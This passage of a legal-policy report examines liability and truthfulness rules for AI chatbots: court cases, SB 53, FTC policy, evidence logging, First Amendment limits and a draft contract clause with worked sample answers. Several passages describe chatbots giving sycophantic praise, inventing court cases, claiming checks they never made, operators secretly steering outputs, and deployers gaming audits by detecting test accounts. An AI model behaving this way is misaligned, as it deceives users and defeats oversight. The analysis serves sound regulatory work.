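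A disclaimer can also defeat the claim. In the English case that established this kind of liability, *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), a bank gave an advertising agency a favourable report on a client that later failed. The House of Lords accepted that an adviser could owe a duty of care, but the bank won because it had given its report "without responsibility".

**Product liability** can remove the need to prove carelessness, but courts have been reluctant to apply it to words. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book aren't a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, much like a compass.

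A chatbot produces text, as a publisher does, but people often use it as a tool for a particular job. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which concerned a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about a companion chatbot's design but not about the ideas expressed in its conversations. The case later settled. The Hangzhou court, by contrast, treated the chatbot in its case as a service and refused to apply product liability.

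Another test may come from California, where a Florida pastor has sued OpenAI. He alleges that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. A win on a product claim would help few people who lose only money, because product liability generally excludes purely financial losses.

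Each of these claims has a large gap, and all of them require an injured person with enough at stake to sue. Moffatt had lost C$650 and sought to recover it in a tribunal designed for small disputes. Most people who receive a wrong answer will do nothing. A securities-style rule therefore adds to the older claims, because a regulator can enforce it over many answers. The older claims remain useful for large individual losses.

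### California's rule for developers' own statements

California already has a small truthfulness obligation for AI companies. Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers of the models trained with the most computing power from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage it. Catastrophic incidents are, broadly, those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their published safety frameworks.

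The rule exempts a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", and the statement must meet both conditions. A safety director who sincerely announces, without opening the results, that a model passed its biological-weapons tests isn't protected. A director who makes a claim that the evidence seems to support but that she knows to be false isn't protected either. The SEC's Rule 175 set the same two conditions for forecasts. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and large developers face a penalty of at most $1 million for each violation.

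This is a good model for statements that a company makes about its own system. A person wrote them, usually with time to check, so a court can examine both their sincerity and their reasonableness. The statute would be clearer if it specified who has to prove these. The company holds the evidence, so it should carry the burden of proof, as the seller does under Section 12 of the Securities Act.

The exemption can't be copied unchanged for a model's answers. "Good faith" would refer either to the model, whose sincerity is hard to establish, or to employees who never saw the answer and would nearly always pass the test. Only the second half, reasonableness under the circumstances, would work for a model's answers. SB 53 doesn't make clear what happens if a developer's chatbot falsely tells a user that the company has followed its safety framework. Under the Munich court's reasoning, the false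 claim would be the developer's own statement, though a Californian court might disagree.

### Fault for each kind of statement

Audit fines can apply to a sample of errors regardless of why the model made them. Fault matters for compensation and heavier penalties, and the right level depends on how easily someone could have prevented the falsehood.

| Statement | Fault needed for compensation | Who answers to the user |
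|---|---|---|
| A company's own claim about its model, such as an error rate | Carelessness or insincerity, which the company must disprove | The company that made the claim |
| An answer about the deployer's own prices, policies or products | None | The deployer |
| A false report of what the system did, such as "I checked the website" | None, if the user lost something by relying on it | The deployer |
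| Any other answer of fact | Negligence, judged against similar systems | The deployer, or the developer if the deployer can't pay |
| A falsehood that continues after a valid complaint | None once the time for correction has passed | Whoever received the complaint and could correct or withdraw the answer |
| A recommendation or prediction | Negligence about its basis | The deployer |

The second row is stricter than *Moffatt*, which required carelessness. The reasons for strict liability under Section 11 apply to this row because a deployer can list its own policies and test the chatbot on every one, much as a company can check every line of a registration statement. They don't apply to the fourth row, because nobody can check every answer about medicine or history in advance.

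For predictions, a negligence test applied to the basis of the prediction is better than the safe harbour's actual-knowledge rule. If a chatbot forecasts mortgage rates from two-year-old figures when it could have searched for current ones, its forecast has no reasonable basis, even if it is hedged.

The penalty should still be higher when a company knew its chatbot would mislead customers. An insurer that instructed its chatbot to conceal the cheaper plan should pay more than one whose chatbot omitted it by mistake, and a regulator can use the instructions to prove which happened.

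### Dividing the cost between developer and deployer

Securities law offers an awkward precedent for dividing responsibility. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the Supreme Court held that only the person with ultimate authority over a statement "makes" it under Rule 10b-5. A speechwriter doesn't make the speech, because the speaker decides what to say. With a chatbot, the deployer decides that answers will appear under its name, but neither the deployer nor the developer decides the content of each answer. If a court applied *Janus* strictly, the developer could argue that its role was like a speechwriter's, and the deployer could argue that it had never seen the answer.

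Later scholarship also leaves open how much each party should pay. The law firm Jones Walker, for example, reads Gervais and Nay as allowing courts to attribute a system's conduct to developers, deployers, integrators or users.

The user should normally be able to claim from the deployer, whose name is on the product. A traveller misled by an airline's chatbot can't be expected to find out which company trained the model, or whether the mistake came from the model or from an outdated document. The deployer can then recover a share from the developer. Where one company is both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT, it bears the whole liability.

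An auditor can estimate each party's share of the losses by experiment. Suppose a property company's chatbot gets 16 of 100 questions about deposits wrong. The auditor puts the same questions to the underlying model without the company's instructions and documents, and the model gets four of those 16 wrong and the rest right. The other 12 errors therefore came from the way the company used the model. If all 16 errors were equally costly, the developer should pay for at most a quarter of the losses.

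That result should change depending on what each company told the other. If the developer warned in its documentation that the model was unreliable on housing law, the deployer took the risk by using it for housing law and should bear the whole loss. If the developer found the weakness in testing and didn't disclose it, the developer should pay for those four errors in full, and a regulator should be able to fine it directly. This gives the developer a reason to disclose what it knows and the deployer a reason to read what is disclosed.

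A large developer could undo all this by insisting on contracts that make the deployer pay for everything. The statute should prevent a developer from contracting out of liability for weaknesses it knew about and concealed. It should also let users claim directly from the developer when the deployer is insolvent. Otherwise, a two-person company that deploys a chatbot could shield a large developer from claims by the people the chatbot misinforms.

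Users can be responsible too. Someone who instructs a chatbot to write a false story about a neighbour and then posts it as true should be liable for it, and someone who coaxes a model into a falsehood in order to sue over it should recover no damages. The deployer should have to prove the user's role from the conversation log, since it keeps that log.

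## Proving a breach within the limits of free-speech law

A voter shows a regulator a screenshot of a chatbot giving the wrong registration deadline. The company asks the chatbot the same question 20 times and gets the right date every time. Both may be telling the truth, because a language model's answers vary from one run to the next. Whether the screenshot is enough to prove a breach depends on who brings the case and what they have to prove.

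### Who could enforce the obligation

A government buyer has the least to prove. It has to show that the vendor broke the contract, but not that the model misled anyone or caused a loss.

But a buyer may not want to enforce its own contract, and someone who gets a false answer from a government chatbot can't make the agency do so. Hickok (2026) points out in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that OMB's memo lets vendors evaluate their own models and asks agencies to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Civil society groups, including hers, had warned OMB that xAI's Grok was neither objective nor neutral, citing its claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, but the government kept expanding its use of Grok.

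The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices. The FTC must show that a claim, omission or practice was material and likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. As Free Press (2026), a media advocacy group, notes, the FTC doesn't have to show that any particular consumer was deceived. It doesn't have to prove intent either. The remedy is weak, because for a first violation the FTC can usually obtain only an order to stop, with fines if the company breaks the order.

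State attorneys general enforce similar state laws, many of which allow fines for a first violation. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked for commitments by January 16, 2026, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter* (2025). The letter relied on existing state laws that require companies to warn users of risks and forbid selling defective products, and it created no new duties, as Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025) explains.

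The attorneys general were mainly worried about chatbots that had encouraged delusions, self-harm and violence, not wrong dates. But their demand that companies notify users exposed to harmful chatbot answers, listed in PYMNTS's *Dozens of State AGs Demand AI Companies Fix ‘Delusion’ Outputs by Chatbots* (2025), would suit a truthfulness obligation well. A company that discovers its chatbot gave the wrong registration deadline for a week can message the people who asked while they still have time to register.

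Private claimants have the heaviest burden. They usually have to prove that the answer was false, that the company was at fault, and that they relied on the answer and lost something as a result. In *Basic v. Levinson*, the Supreme Court let investors presume reliance, because a public falsehood affects the share price and everyone who trades relies on that price. A chatbot's answer doesn't affect a shared price that all its users rely on. Each user also sees a different answer, so a court would struggle to treat thousands of users as one class. A statute could presume reliance where the user asked a direct question and then acted in line with the answer, but the user would still have to prove the loss.

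### The FTC's unfinished position on AI

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the FTC to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to AI models' "truthful outputs". Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* gives the deadline as 90 days, which the Commission missed by nearly four months. On July 1, 2026, it proposed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) and took comments until the end of the month. It doesn't seem to have adopted a final version. Even a final statement would only give the Commission's interpretation of the ban, which is in Section 5 of the FTC Act, and courts could disagree.

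The Commission's theory, summarised in Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), is that AI companies have represented, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems try to give users accurate answers. A company that secretly steers its system towards some other objective may therefore be deceiving its users. The Commission doesn't regard hallucinations that result from the limits of the technology as deceptive in themselves, but a company that misrepresents how often they happen may break the law.

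Under this theory, a chatbot that gives the wrong registration deadline out of ignorance has not deceived anyone. The insurer's hidden instruction to recommend Plan A might well count as deception, although the Commission's main examples are ideological. The proposal is closer to a duty of honesty than a duty of truthfulness, and an investigator would look for proof in the system's instructions and training records, not in its error rate.

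A company can avoid liability by disclosing what it has designed the system to prioritise. The disclosure must be prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect, so a line in the terms of service may not be enough. The Commission also argues that obeying a state law doesn't excuse undisclosed steering, and that federal law may override state laws that require it. Its chief example is Colorado's AI law, which is meant to prevent discrimination. A state law that required accurate answers would be much harder to attack on this ground.

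### One false answer and a rate of false answers

In most securities cases, nobody disputes what the company said. When American Express predicted "substantially lower" losses, the judges read the same words as the investors, and the parties argued about whether those words were misleading and what the executives knew. With a chatbot, the parties may not agree on what it told the user. Even if they do, the answer one voter received is poor evidence of what the chatbot told everyone else.

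The company's 20 correct reruns don't rule out a recurring error. A chatbot that gave the wrong date 14% of the time would still answer correctly in all 20 runs about one time in 20. An investigator needs about 60 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs 5% of the time. Each run should include the voter's exact wording and any earlier messages in the conversation, because either can change the answer.

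Proving an error rate requires many different questions, because repeating the same ones adds little information. Suppose an auditor can collect 1,000 answers, the true error rate is 10%, and the model tends to answer a given question either always correctly or always incorrectly. If the auditor asks 50 questions 20 times each, the estimate could easily be off by eight percentage points. Asking 1,000 different questions reduces that error to about two points.

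A rule should distinguish between the two kinds of proof. A user who wants compensation for one false answer needs a reliable record of that answer, and the chatbot's general accuracy matters only in deciding fault. A regulator who wants to fine a company for an unreliable system needs a representative sample of its answers. Screenshots collected online don't provide one, because people post the funniest errors and ignore the correct answers. The regulator doesn't need a sample when an error has a fixed cause. If the deployer's instructions contain the wrong deadline, that document alone proves that the company presented the error to everyone who asked.

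### What the company has to record

The first step in any dispute is to establish what the model said, using a log of the conversation. The log should include the user's question, the reply, the model and its settings, the deployer's instructions and any web pages the model retrieved.

Hardly any deployer can keep adequate audit logs alone. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement told GSA that audit logging depends on the cooperation of the company that provides the model, and that its members often can't compel that cooperation. The developer should therefore be required to attach an exact version number to every answer, and the deployer to store it with the conversation. "GPT-6" isn't exact enough if the developer changes the model every few weeks under the same name.

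The developer should also keep each retired version in working order for as long as someone could bring a claim about it. Otherwise, evidence would be lost with every update, and the developer could respond to a complaint about October's model by testing December's, which may have improved because of complaints like that one.

Retaining logs creates a privacy problem, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. In May 2025, the judge in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that complying would break its promises to users, and the obligation ended that autumn. A truthfulness rule doesn't need such broad retention. A deployer could add a digital signature to each answer, a code that only it could have produced and that stops matching if anyone edits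 the text. A user who saved the answer could then prove it was real, even if the deployer had deleted its copy.

If the company kept neither a log nor a signature, the court should presume that a plausible screenshot is accurate. This gives companies a reason to keep records and puts very little burden on honest ones.

Complaints are also evidence if someone other than the vendor sees them. Hickok criticises the reporting channels that OMB requires because the reports usually go only to the vendor, which decides whether anything needs to change. If a rule treats a vendor as knowing about a falsehood five days after a valid complaint, enforcing it requires proof of when the complaint arrived. The simplest solution is to route complaints through a regulator's website, so that the regulator can record the date, forward the complaint and later check whether the vendor corrected the answer.

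### Secret questions and fair warning

Keeping test questions secret stops developers from tuning their models to the test, a risk Hickok also sees in popular benchmarks. But a company facing a fine can fairly complain if it can't find out what the test covers until it has failed.

Restaurants know the hygiene code but not the date of the inspection, and a similar compromise could work for testing language models. A regulator could publish the subjects, the grading rules, the required score and 100 sample questions, and keep the other questions secret. If a company failed, it would receive every question it got wrong, with the answer key, and could challenge any of them before the regulator imposed a penalty. The regulator would then retire those questions and write new ones. Replacing questions costs money, but a court would be unlikely to uphold a fine based on evidence that the accused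 company never saw.

Test questions are also hard to keep secret, because the auditor has to send them to the company's system, where the company can find them in its logs. If the company recognises the auditor's account, it could route the test to a better model. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. An auditor should use ordinary accounts and mix the test questions with others, then compare the results with those from a random sample of real conversations. If a chatbot got 3% of test questions wrong and 12% of similar real ones, the difference would need explaining.

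The regulator should also deposit the questions and the answer key with an independent body before the test begins, so the company knows that nobody picked the questions after seeing its answers.

### When the state may punish a falsehood

A truthfulness obligation may be unconstitutional even if an enforcer can prove a breach. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, including some false speech.

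In 2007, Xavier Alvarez, a new member of a California water board, falsely claimed at a meeting that he was a retired marine and had received the Medal of Honor. Prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act, which made it a crime to falsely claim a military medal. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck the law down by six votes to three.

Four of the six justices rejected the idea that false statements in general fall outside the First Amendment. If the government could punish a lie without proving anything beyond the lie itself, they wrote, it would have a "broad censorial power unprecedented in this Court's cases". They thought that public ridicule and an online list of medal winners would deal with liars like Alvarez. The other two, Justices Breyer and Kagan, applied a less demanding test. They noted that valid laws against falsehood usually require proof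 of harm to identifiable victims, or apply only where a lie is especially likely to cause harm. No justice doubted that the state may punish fraud.

A statute saying only that "the model shall be truthful" would resemble the Stolen Valor Act, because it would punish falsehoods whether or not they mattered to anyone. The limits that make an obligation workable also help make it constitutional. A rule that applies only to companies that failed to take care, and only to false statements of material fact that users are likely to rely on, looks much more like the laws Breyer had in mind.

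Misleading commercial speech has no First Amendment protection. An advertisement about a chatbot's accuracy is clearly commercial, and an airline chatbot's answer about the airline's own fares probably is too. A general chatbot's answer about the causes of the First World War probably isn't, even if the user pays for a subscription, just as charging for a newspaper doesn't turn its articles into advertisements.

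The same limit arose in securities law in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). The SEC had revoked Christopher Lowe's registration as an investment adviser after several criminal convictions, and it tried to stop him from publishing investment newsletters. The Supreme Court held that the law on advisers didn't cover genuine publications that gave every subscriber the same impersonal advice. Three justices would have held that the First Amendment protected him. A chatbot gives a personal reply to someone who tells it their age and savings and asks what to do with a pension, so in this respect it resembles an adviser more than a newsletter.

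### When the state may require a disclosure

A law that requires a company to publish error rates, warnings or test results compels it to speak. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device that they would owe no legal fees if they recovered nothing, but he didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for this half-truth. Under that decision, a state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in advertising about the terms of a service, if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome.

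The Court showed the limits of that rule in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court ruled that *Zauderer* didn't apply, because the notice wasn't about the centres' own services and its subject was controversial. The Court also rejected a second notice, for unlicensed centres, because the state hadn't shown that it was needed and it was too burdensome. For example, a centre whose billboard read "Choose Life" might have had to add a 29-word government statement in as many as 13 languages.

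The digital-rights organisation CDT (2025) distinguishes rules that make a company disclose facts about its product, which get the fairly lenient *Zauderer* review, from rules that compel "speech about speech", which face a stricter test. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), for example, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech and extremism.

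A rule that a company must publish its chatbot's error rate on election dates should fall on the safer side of this line. A rule that the company must announce that its chatbot "puts ideology before accuracy" would be much harder to defend, since the company would have to accept the government's description of its values. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three groups that campaign for free expression online, raised this objection to the FTC's proposal. They accept that the government might lawfully require companies to publish the instructions they give their models, because those already exist and nobody can dispute their wording. They are more doubtful about compulsory benchmark scores, since many benchmarks don't measure what they are supposed to.

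The law may be changing. xAI has sued to block a California statute that requires developers to publish information about their training data, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* announces a brief defending the statute. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) treats California as an early test of how courts will review such laws.

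### Whether a model's answer is protected speech

All of this matters less if a chatbot's answers aren't speech in the constitutional sense. Character Technologies argued that they are when it asked a Florida federal court to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to accept this at that early stage because the company hadn't explained why a language model's words are speech. She did let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The attorneys general cited a May 2025 order from that court in their December letter, which the Iowa Attorney General has posted. The case settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling, and it binds no one outside the case.

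Peter Salib, a law professor, argues that protected speech needs a protected speaker, and that a model's output doesn't communicate anyone's message. He would still give the output some protection, the kind that covers loudspeakers and other tools people use to speak and listen. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, similarly questions who is speaking.

Public Knowledge and its co-authors reply that developers express their judgement when they choose training data, reward some answers over others and write instructions. They rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about which posts to display as protected expression. FIRE's *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems* adds that the First Amendment still applies when a new technology appears, though fraud and defamation remain illegal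 when someone commits them with AI.

*Moody* supports the developers only in part. Training a model never to insult people expresses a view, but a model that gives the deadline as ten days later than it is doesn't express a view that anyone at the company holds. Justice Barrett wrote separately in *Moody* that the answer might change where a company leaves the decisions to an AI system. Users' right to receive information is a firmer basis for protection because it doesn't depend on identifying a speaker. That right would weigh heavily against a rule that made chatbots refuse political questions, but only lightly against one that penalised wrong deadlines.

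A company that claims its chatbot's answers as its own expression will also find it harder to disown a false answer when somebody sues over it.

A drafter should assume that courts will treat a model's answers as protected speech. Even then, a rule limited to careless and material falsehoods has a good chance of surviving a free-speech challenge. If courts decide that output isn't speech, the drafter will have lost little by limiting the rule this way.

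### What the government may demand as a buyer

A government agency that buys a chatbot for its benefits office is choosing a tool for its own work. It can require accurate answers, a neutral tone or answers under 100 words, and a vendor who objects can sell to someone else. These terms don't change anyone else's access to speech. A law that imposed them on every chatbot would control what private companies may offer and what the public may read. Even Public Knowledge and its co-authors, who strongly oppose the FTC's proposal, concede that the order on "woke AI" may be lawful for models the government buys.

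That power doesn't let the government use a contract to control speech outside it. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), Congress had required groups that received HIV funding to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court held that the government could decide what its money paid for, but couldn't make recipients profess its view as their own. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing government work in retaliation for criticising officials.

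An agency may require that the version of a model it buys give both sides of a dispute over minimum wages. It probably may not cancel the contract because the chatbot the developer sells to everyone else criticised the president, or require the developer to change that chatbot. These limits are hard to enforce. A developer that finds it cheaper to maintain one model than two might give everyone the government's version, and an agency that can suspend a model at any time doesn't have to state its real reason for doing so.

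### Could an official truth test become political?

Critics of the federal rules think it already has. Public Knowledge and its co-authors point out that the FTC's examples of distortion, such as a developer correcting "historical injustices" or pursuing "so-called 'equity'", come from one side of American politics. They warn that a later Commission could use the same theory against a chatbot's answers on climate science or vaccines. They also ask readers to imagine the FTC ordering newspapers with an undisclosed slant to change their editing or print a disclaimer. Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, add that replacing many state regulators with one federal regulator doesn't help if the federal regulator still burdens expression.

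Officials can also apply a political test by being lenient. If Hickok is right about Grok, the government adopted a standard of objectivity and then didn't apply it to a vendor it favoured.

Supporters of the FTC's proposal also have a reasonable case. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, thinks that parts of the proposal depart from established law, but that its central concern is genuine, because people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know whether its designers gave it other aims. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), from the national-security think tank FDD, likewise treats the integrity of AI answers as a matter of consumer protection. Secret steering does happen. In February 2025, users found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources saying that Elon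 Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed the line and blamed an employee. A regulator could have proved that case from the instructions alone, without ruling on whether either man spreads misinformation.

The free-speech concern is more convincing when officials would have to decide a disputed question than when they would only look up a date. But official sources aren't always a safe answer key. In November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website to state that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" isn't evidence-based, although large studies have found no link. A chatbot whose answer matched the studies would have failed a test graded against that page.

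Official decisions set registration deadlines, court fees, tax thresholds and the number of days a landlord has to return a deposit. On vaccines or the climate, an agency only reports what others have found, and it can be wrong or under pressure. A compulsory test with fines should therefore use only questions about facts that official decisions set. For medicine and science, the rule can still punish false claims about what a source contains, such as an invented study or a misquoted drug label, without making any agency decide which scientific claims are true.

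The regulator should also put the same questions to every large vendor and publish all the results once the test is over. If it then fined one company for errors that its competitors had made just as often, anyone could see the disparity in the results, and the company could use them in court.

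## A draft clause tested on sample answers

In August 2026, four civil-liberties groups asked GSA to remove the "unbiased AI principles" from its draft clause. EPIC (2026), one of the four, called the requirements ill-defined. GSA's final text dropped most uses of the phrase, as Will reported, but a contractor that must use "reasonable efforts" still has to guess which answers would put it in breach. The illustrative draft below is more definite. It is written for a chatbot that a deployer offers to the public or to an agency's staff, and the parties or a legislature would have to choose their own numbers.

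### The draft

> **1. Scope.** This obligation covers every answer to a request for facts or analysis. It does not cover fiction or role-play, unless a reasonable user would take a claim in it as information about the real world. No term of service can narrow this paragraph.

The user's request determines what the clause covers, so a deployer can't avoid the obligation by labelling its chatbot "for entertainment". The clause's first sentence borrows from the executive order's truth-seeking principle. Its last sentence follows the final version of GSA's clause, which overrides a contractor's conflicting terms of service, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

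> **2. False facts.** The deployer is in breach if the system makes a false statement of material fact. The breach is minor if the statement comes with a hedge that meets paragraph 5, and full otherwise. Words such as "I think" do not turn a checkable claim into an opinion. Doses, deadlines, prices and legal rights are material unless the deployer proves otherwise.

This paragraph tests truthfulness rather than honesty, and leaves the deployer's carelessness to the remedies.

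> **3. Basis.** The system shall not misdescribe what it did to reach an answer. It shall not give an opinion or prediction in words that imply a check it did not make, or more certainty than its evidence supports.

An investigator can apply this to opinions by looking at what the system did, without deciding whether it has beliefs.

> **4. Praise.** Praise too vague to rely on is not a breach, unless the user asked for an assessment and the praise conflicts with facts in the conversation.

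Like securities law, the draft clause exempts puffery, except when the user wanted a judgement and had already supplied facts that contradict the reply.

> **5. Hedges.** A hedge counts only if it appears beside the claim, gives either a true reason for the doubt or a place to check the claim, and does not understate a failure rate that the deployer knew of or would have found by testing. A general disclaimer does not count, nor does a hedge on a claim that the system could readily have checked.

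The clause gives credit for a hedge that helps the reader. The words "would have found by testing" prevent a deployer from benefiting by not testing.

> **6. Calibration.** For each subject on an agreed list, an independent tester must collect 1,200 material claims that the system stated without a hedge or as almost certain, each from the answer to a different question. At least 1,089 must be right.

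The draft clause's test covers the answers that users have least reason to check. The standard is 92%, or 1,104 of 1,200 answers, and the pass mark is slightly lower to allow for chance.

> **7. Useful answers.** On the same subjects, and in every language the deployer supports, the system shall correctly answer at least 70% of the questions that a reliable source can settle, expressing no more doubt than "likely".

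Refusals count against the deployer in aggregate, but the system can decline any particular question. GSA's March draft was stricter in one respect, because it barred systems from refusing a task on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies". The law firm Baker Botts saw a tension between that ban and the draft's requirement for truthful outputs.

> **8. Correction and notice.** Within five working days of a complaint that gives some evidence that a specific statement is false, the deployer shall check the statement and, if it is false, correct it and tell any users it can reach who received it. Within seven days of finding that a change has made answers less accurate, the deployer shall report the change, its purpose, how it was evaluated and any harm found.

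These deadlines apply to the response, which the deployer controls. The second deadline copies GSA's final clause. In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Zava (2026) points out that the seven days start when the problem is discovered, so the buyer gets no advance warning.

> **9. Remedies.** For each error the tester finds, the deployer shall pay a charge that rises with the confidence the system expressed. If the system fails a test under paragraph 6 or 7, the deployer shall receive written notice with the evidence. If the deployer has not fixed the problem within 30 days, the buyer or regulator may suspend the system's use on that subject. A user who loses something by relying on an answer that breached this obligation may recover the loss if the deployer was careless. The user need not prove carelessness if the answer concerned the deployer's own prices, policies or products,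 or misdescribed what the system did. The deployer shall pay a further penalty if a person chose the falsehood.

The draft clause keeps charges separate from compensation. Its written notice resembles the one in GSA's June draft, under which a contractor owed the cost of removing its system only if it had failed to fix the breach after receiving notice (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). In our clause, the notice period delays suspension but doesn't cancel the charges. If a company could avoid every charge by fixing errors after someone else found them, it would have little reason to look for them itself.

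### Eight sample answers

**A wrong dose, stated flatly.** A user asks how many 500 mg paracetamol tablets an adult can take in 24 hours, and the chatbot answers, "Up to 12." The limit on the packet is eight. This is a full breach of paragraph 2. The user can prove it with a reliable copy of the answer and the official label, and doesn't have to show that she took the tablets. If she took them and needed treatment, she would also have to prove carelessness to recover her costs. Her case would be stronger if nearly every comparable chatbot answered "eight".

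**The same dose with a specific doubt.** Suppose the chatbot had instead answered, "I think it's up to 12, but I haven't looked this up, and the limit depends on the strength of the tablets, so check the packet." The dose is just as wrong, and paragraph 5 determines whether the breach is full or minor. If the chatbot had a search tool, the breach is full because it could have found the label in seconds. Without one, the breach is minor unless the deployer's tests show that the chatbot often gets doses wrong. An investigator therefore needs a list of the chatbot's tools and the deployer's test results for questions about medicines.

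A user who has thrown the packet away might still take 12 tablets. A pharmacy chain buying a chatbot could reasonably delete the hedge protection for doses, so that the chatbot would have to quote the label or refer the user to a pharmacist.

**An invented court case.** The chatbot tells a tenant that *Ellery v. Brandt Holdings* (2018) entitles her to three times her deposit, but the case does not exist. This breaches paragraph 2, because whether a case exists is a question of fact, and paragraph 3, because the citation implies that a real judgment supports the advice. Proving that something doesn't exist is awkward, so the quickest method is to ask the deployer to produce the judgment. A search of the court's records would confirm the result.

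The deployer would have trouble showing that it had taken care, because its software could have looked up each citation before displaying it and removed any it couldn't find. Vought's memo already lets federal buyers request details of similar features that make a model cite its sources or show where an answer came from.

**"I think this contract is lawful."** A user uploads a 30-page contract. The file fails to open, but the chatbot gives this opinion anyway. The answer breaches paragraph 3 even if the contract turns out to be lawful, because a person who uploads a contract will assume the system read it. The closest example in *Omnicare* is a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

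The log would show whether any text from the file reached the model. According to Zava, GSA's final clause requires contractors to provide a summary of an agentic system's actions and sources, but only those the system records. A drafter should therefore require the deployer to record which files the system opened, and let a court assume that the system read nothing if there is no record.

The amount of reading that an opinion implies also depends on what the user provided. The U.S. Supreme Court (2015) noted in *Omnicare* that investors might sometimes expect a company to rely on regulators' advice or consistent industry practice instead of a lawyer's opinion. Similarly, if the user had pasted one clause and asked about it, the chatbot wouldn't have implied that it had read the other 29 pages.

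**Praise for a weak business plan.** A user plans to start a mobile dog-grooming business and asks whether the plan is ready to show a bank. The plan is based on grooming six dogs a day at $50 each, 20 days a month, for monthly revenue of $6,000 against costs of $7,500. The chatbot replies, "This is a fantastic plan, and any bank would be impressed." This answer breaches paragraph 4 because the user asked for an assessment and the plan loses $1,500 a month on its own figures. The conversation contains all the evidence needed to establish the breach.

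If the costs were $5,500, the same praise would probably not be a breach, even if a banker would find the plan mediocre. The draft clause is meant to exclude such cases.

A user asks two chatbots to forecast a company's share price. One answers, "It'll reach $80 by June." The other answers, "I estimate $80 by June if sales keep growing at 10% a year. But one customer buys a third of the company's output and its contract ends in March, so $50 is also quite possible." In June the shares trade at $55.

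The price in June doesn't prove a breach by either chatbot. The first one breached paragraph 3 on the day it answered, and would have done so even if the shares had reached $80, because nobody has evidence that supports such certainty about a share price. An investigator could confirm this by comparing that chatbot's earlier unhedged forecasts with the prices that followed.

The second forecast complies if its reasons are true. Those reasons resemble the "important factors" in the U.S. Code's safe harbour, which could make the result differ from the forecast. A general warning such as "Markets are unpredictable" would add almost nothing. The log should show whether the chatbot took the growth rate and the contract's end date from a current source.

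**A wrong polling date under a general disclaimer.** A chatbot answers, "Your polling place is open on November 4," above the usual notice that it can make mistakes. The election is on November 3. This is a full breach of paragraph 2, because a deadline is material by default and a general disclaimer earns no credit under paragraph 5. A copy of the answer and the county's calendar are enough to prove the breach.

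If the voter learns the right date from a poster and votes, the breach remains but he has no loss to compensate. If he misses the election, he has lost his chance to vote, which has no market price, and a court might award him nothing. A legislature that wants such voters compensated should set a fixed sum.

**A refusal to answer an easy question.** A voter asks when the polls close, and the chatbot replies that it can't help with elections. Paragraph 7 applies, but one refusal isn't a breach. The tester has to show that the system gave usable, correct answers to fewer than 70% of the settled questions on voting. The Spanish results in the October voting test suggest that testing only in English could miss the problem.

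Whether a refusal breaches the clause also depends on the list of subjects. A shoe shop's chatbot can refuse every question about elections without a breach, because the shop and its customers have no reason to put elections on the list.

### Complying in form only

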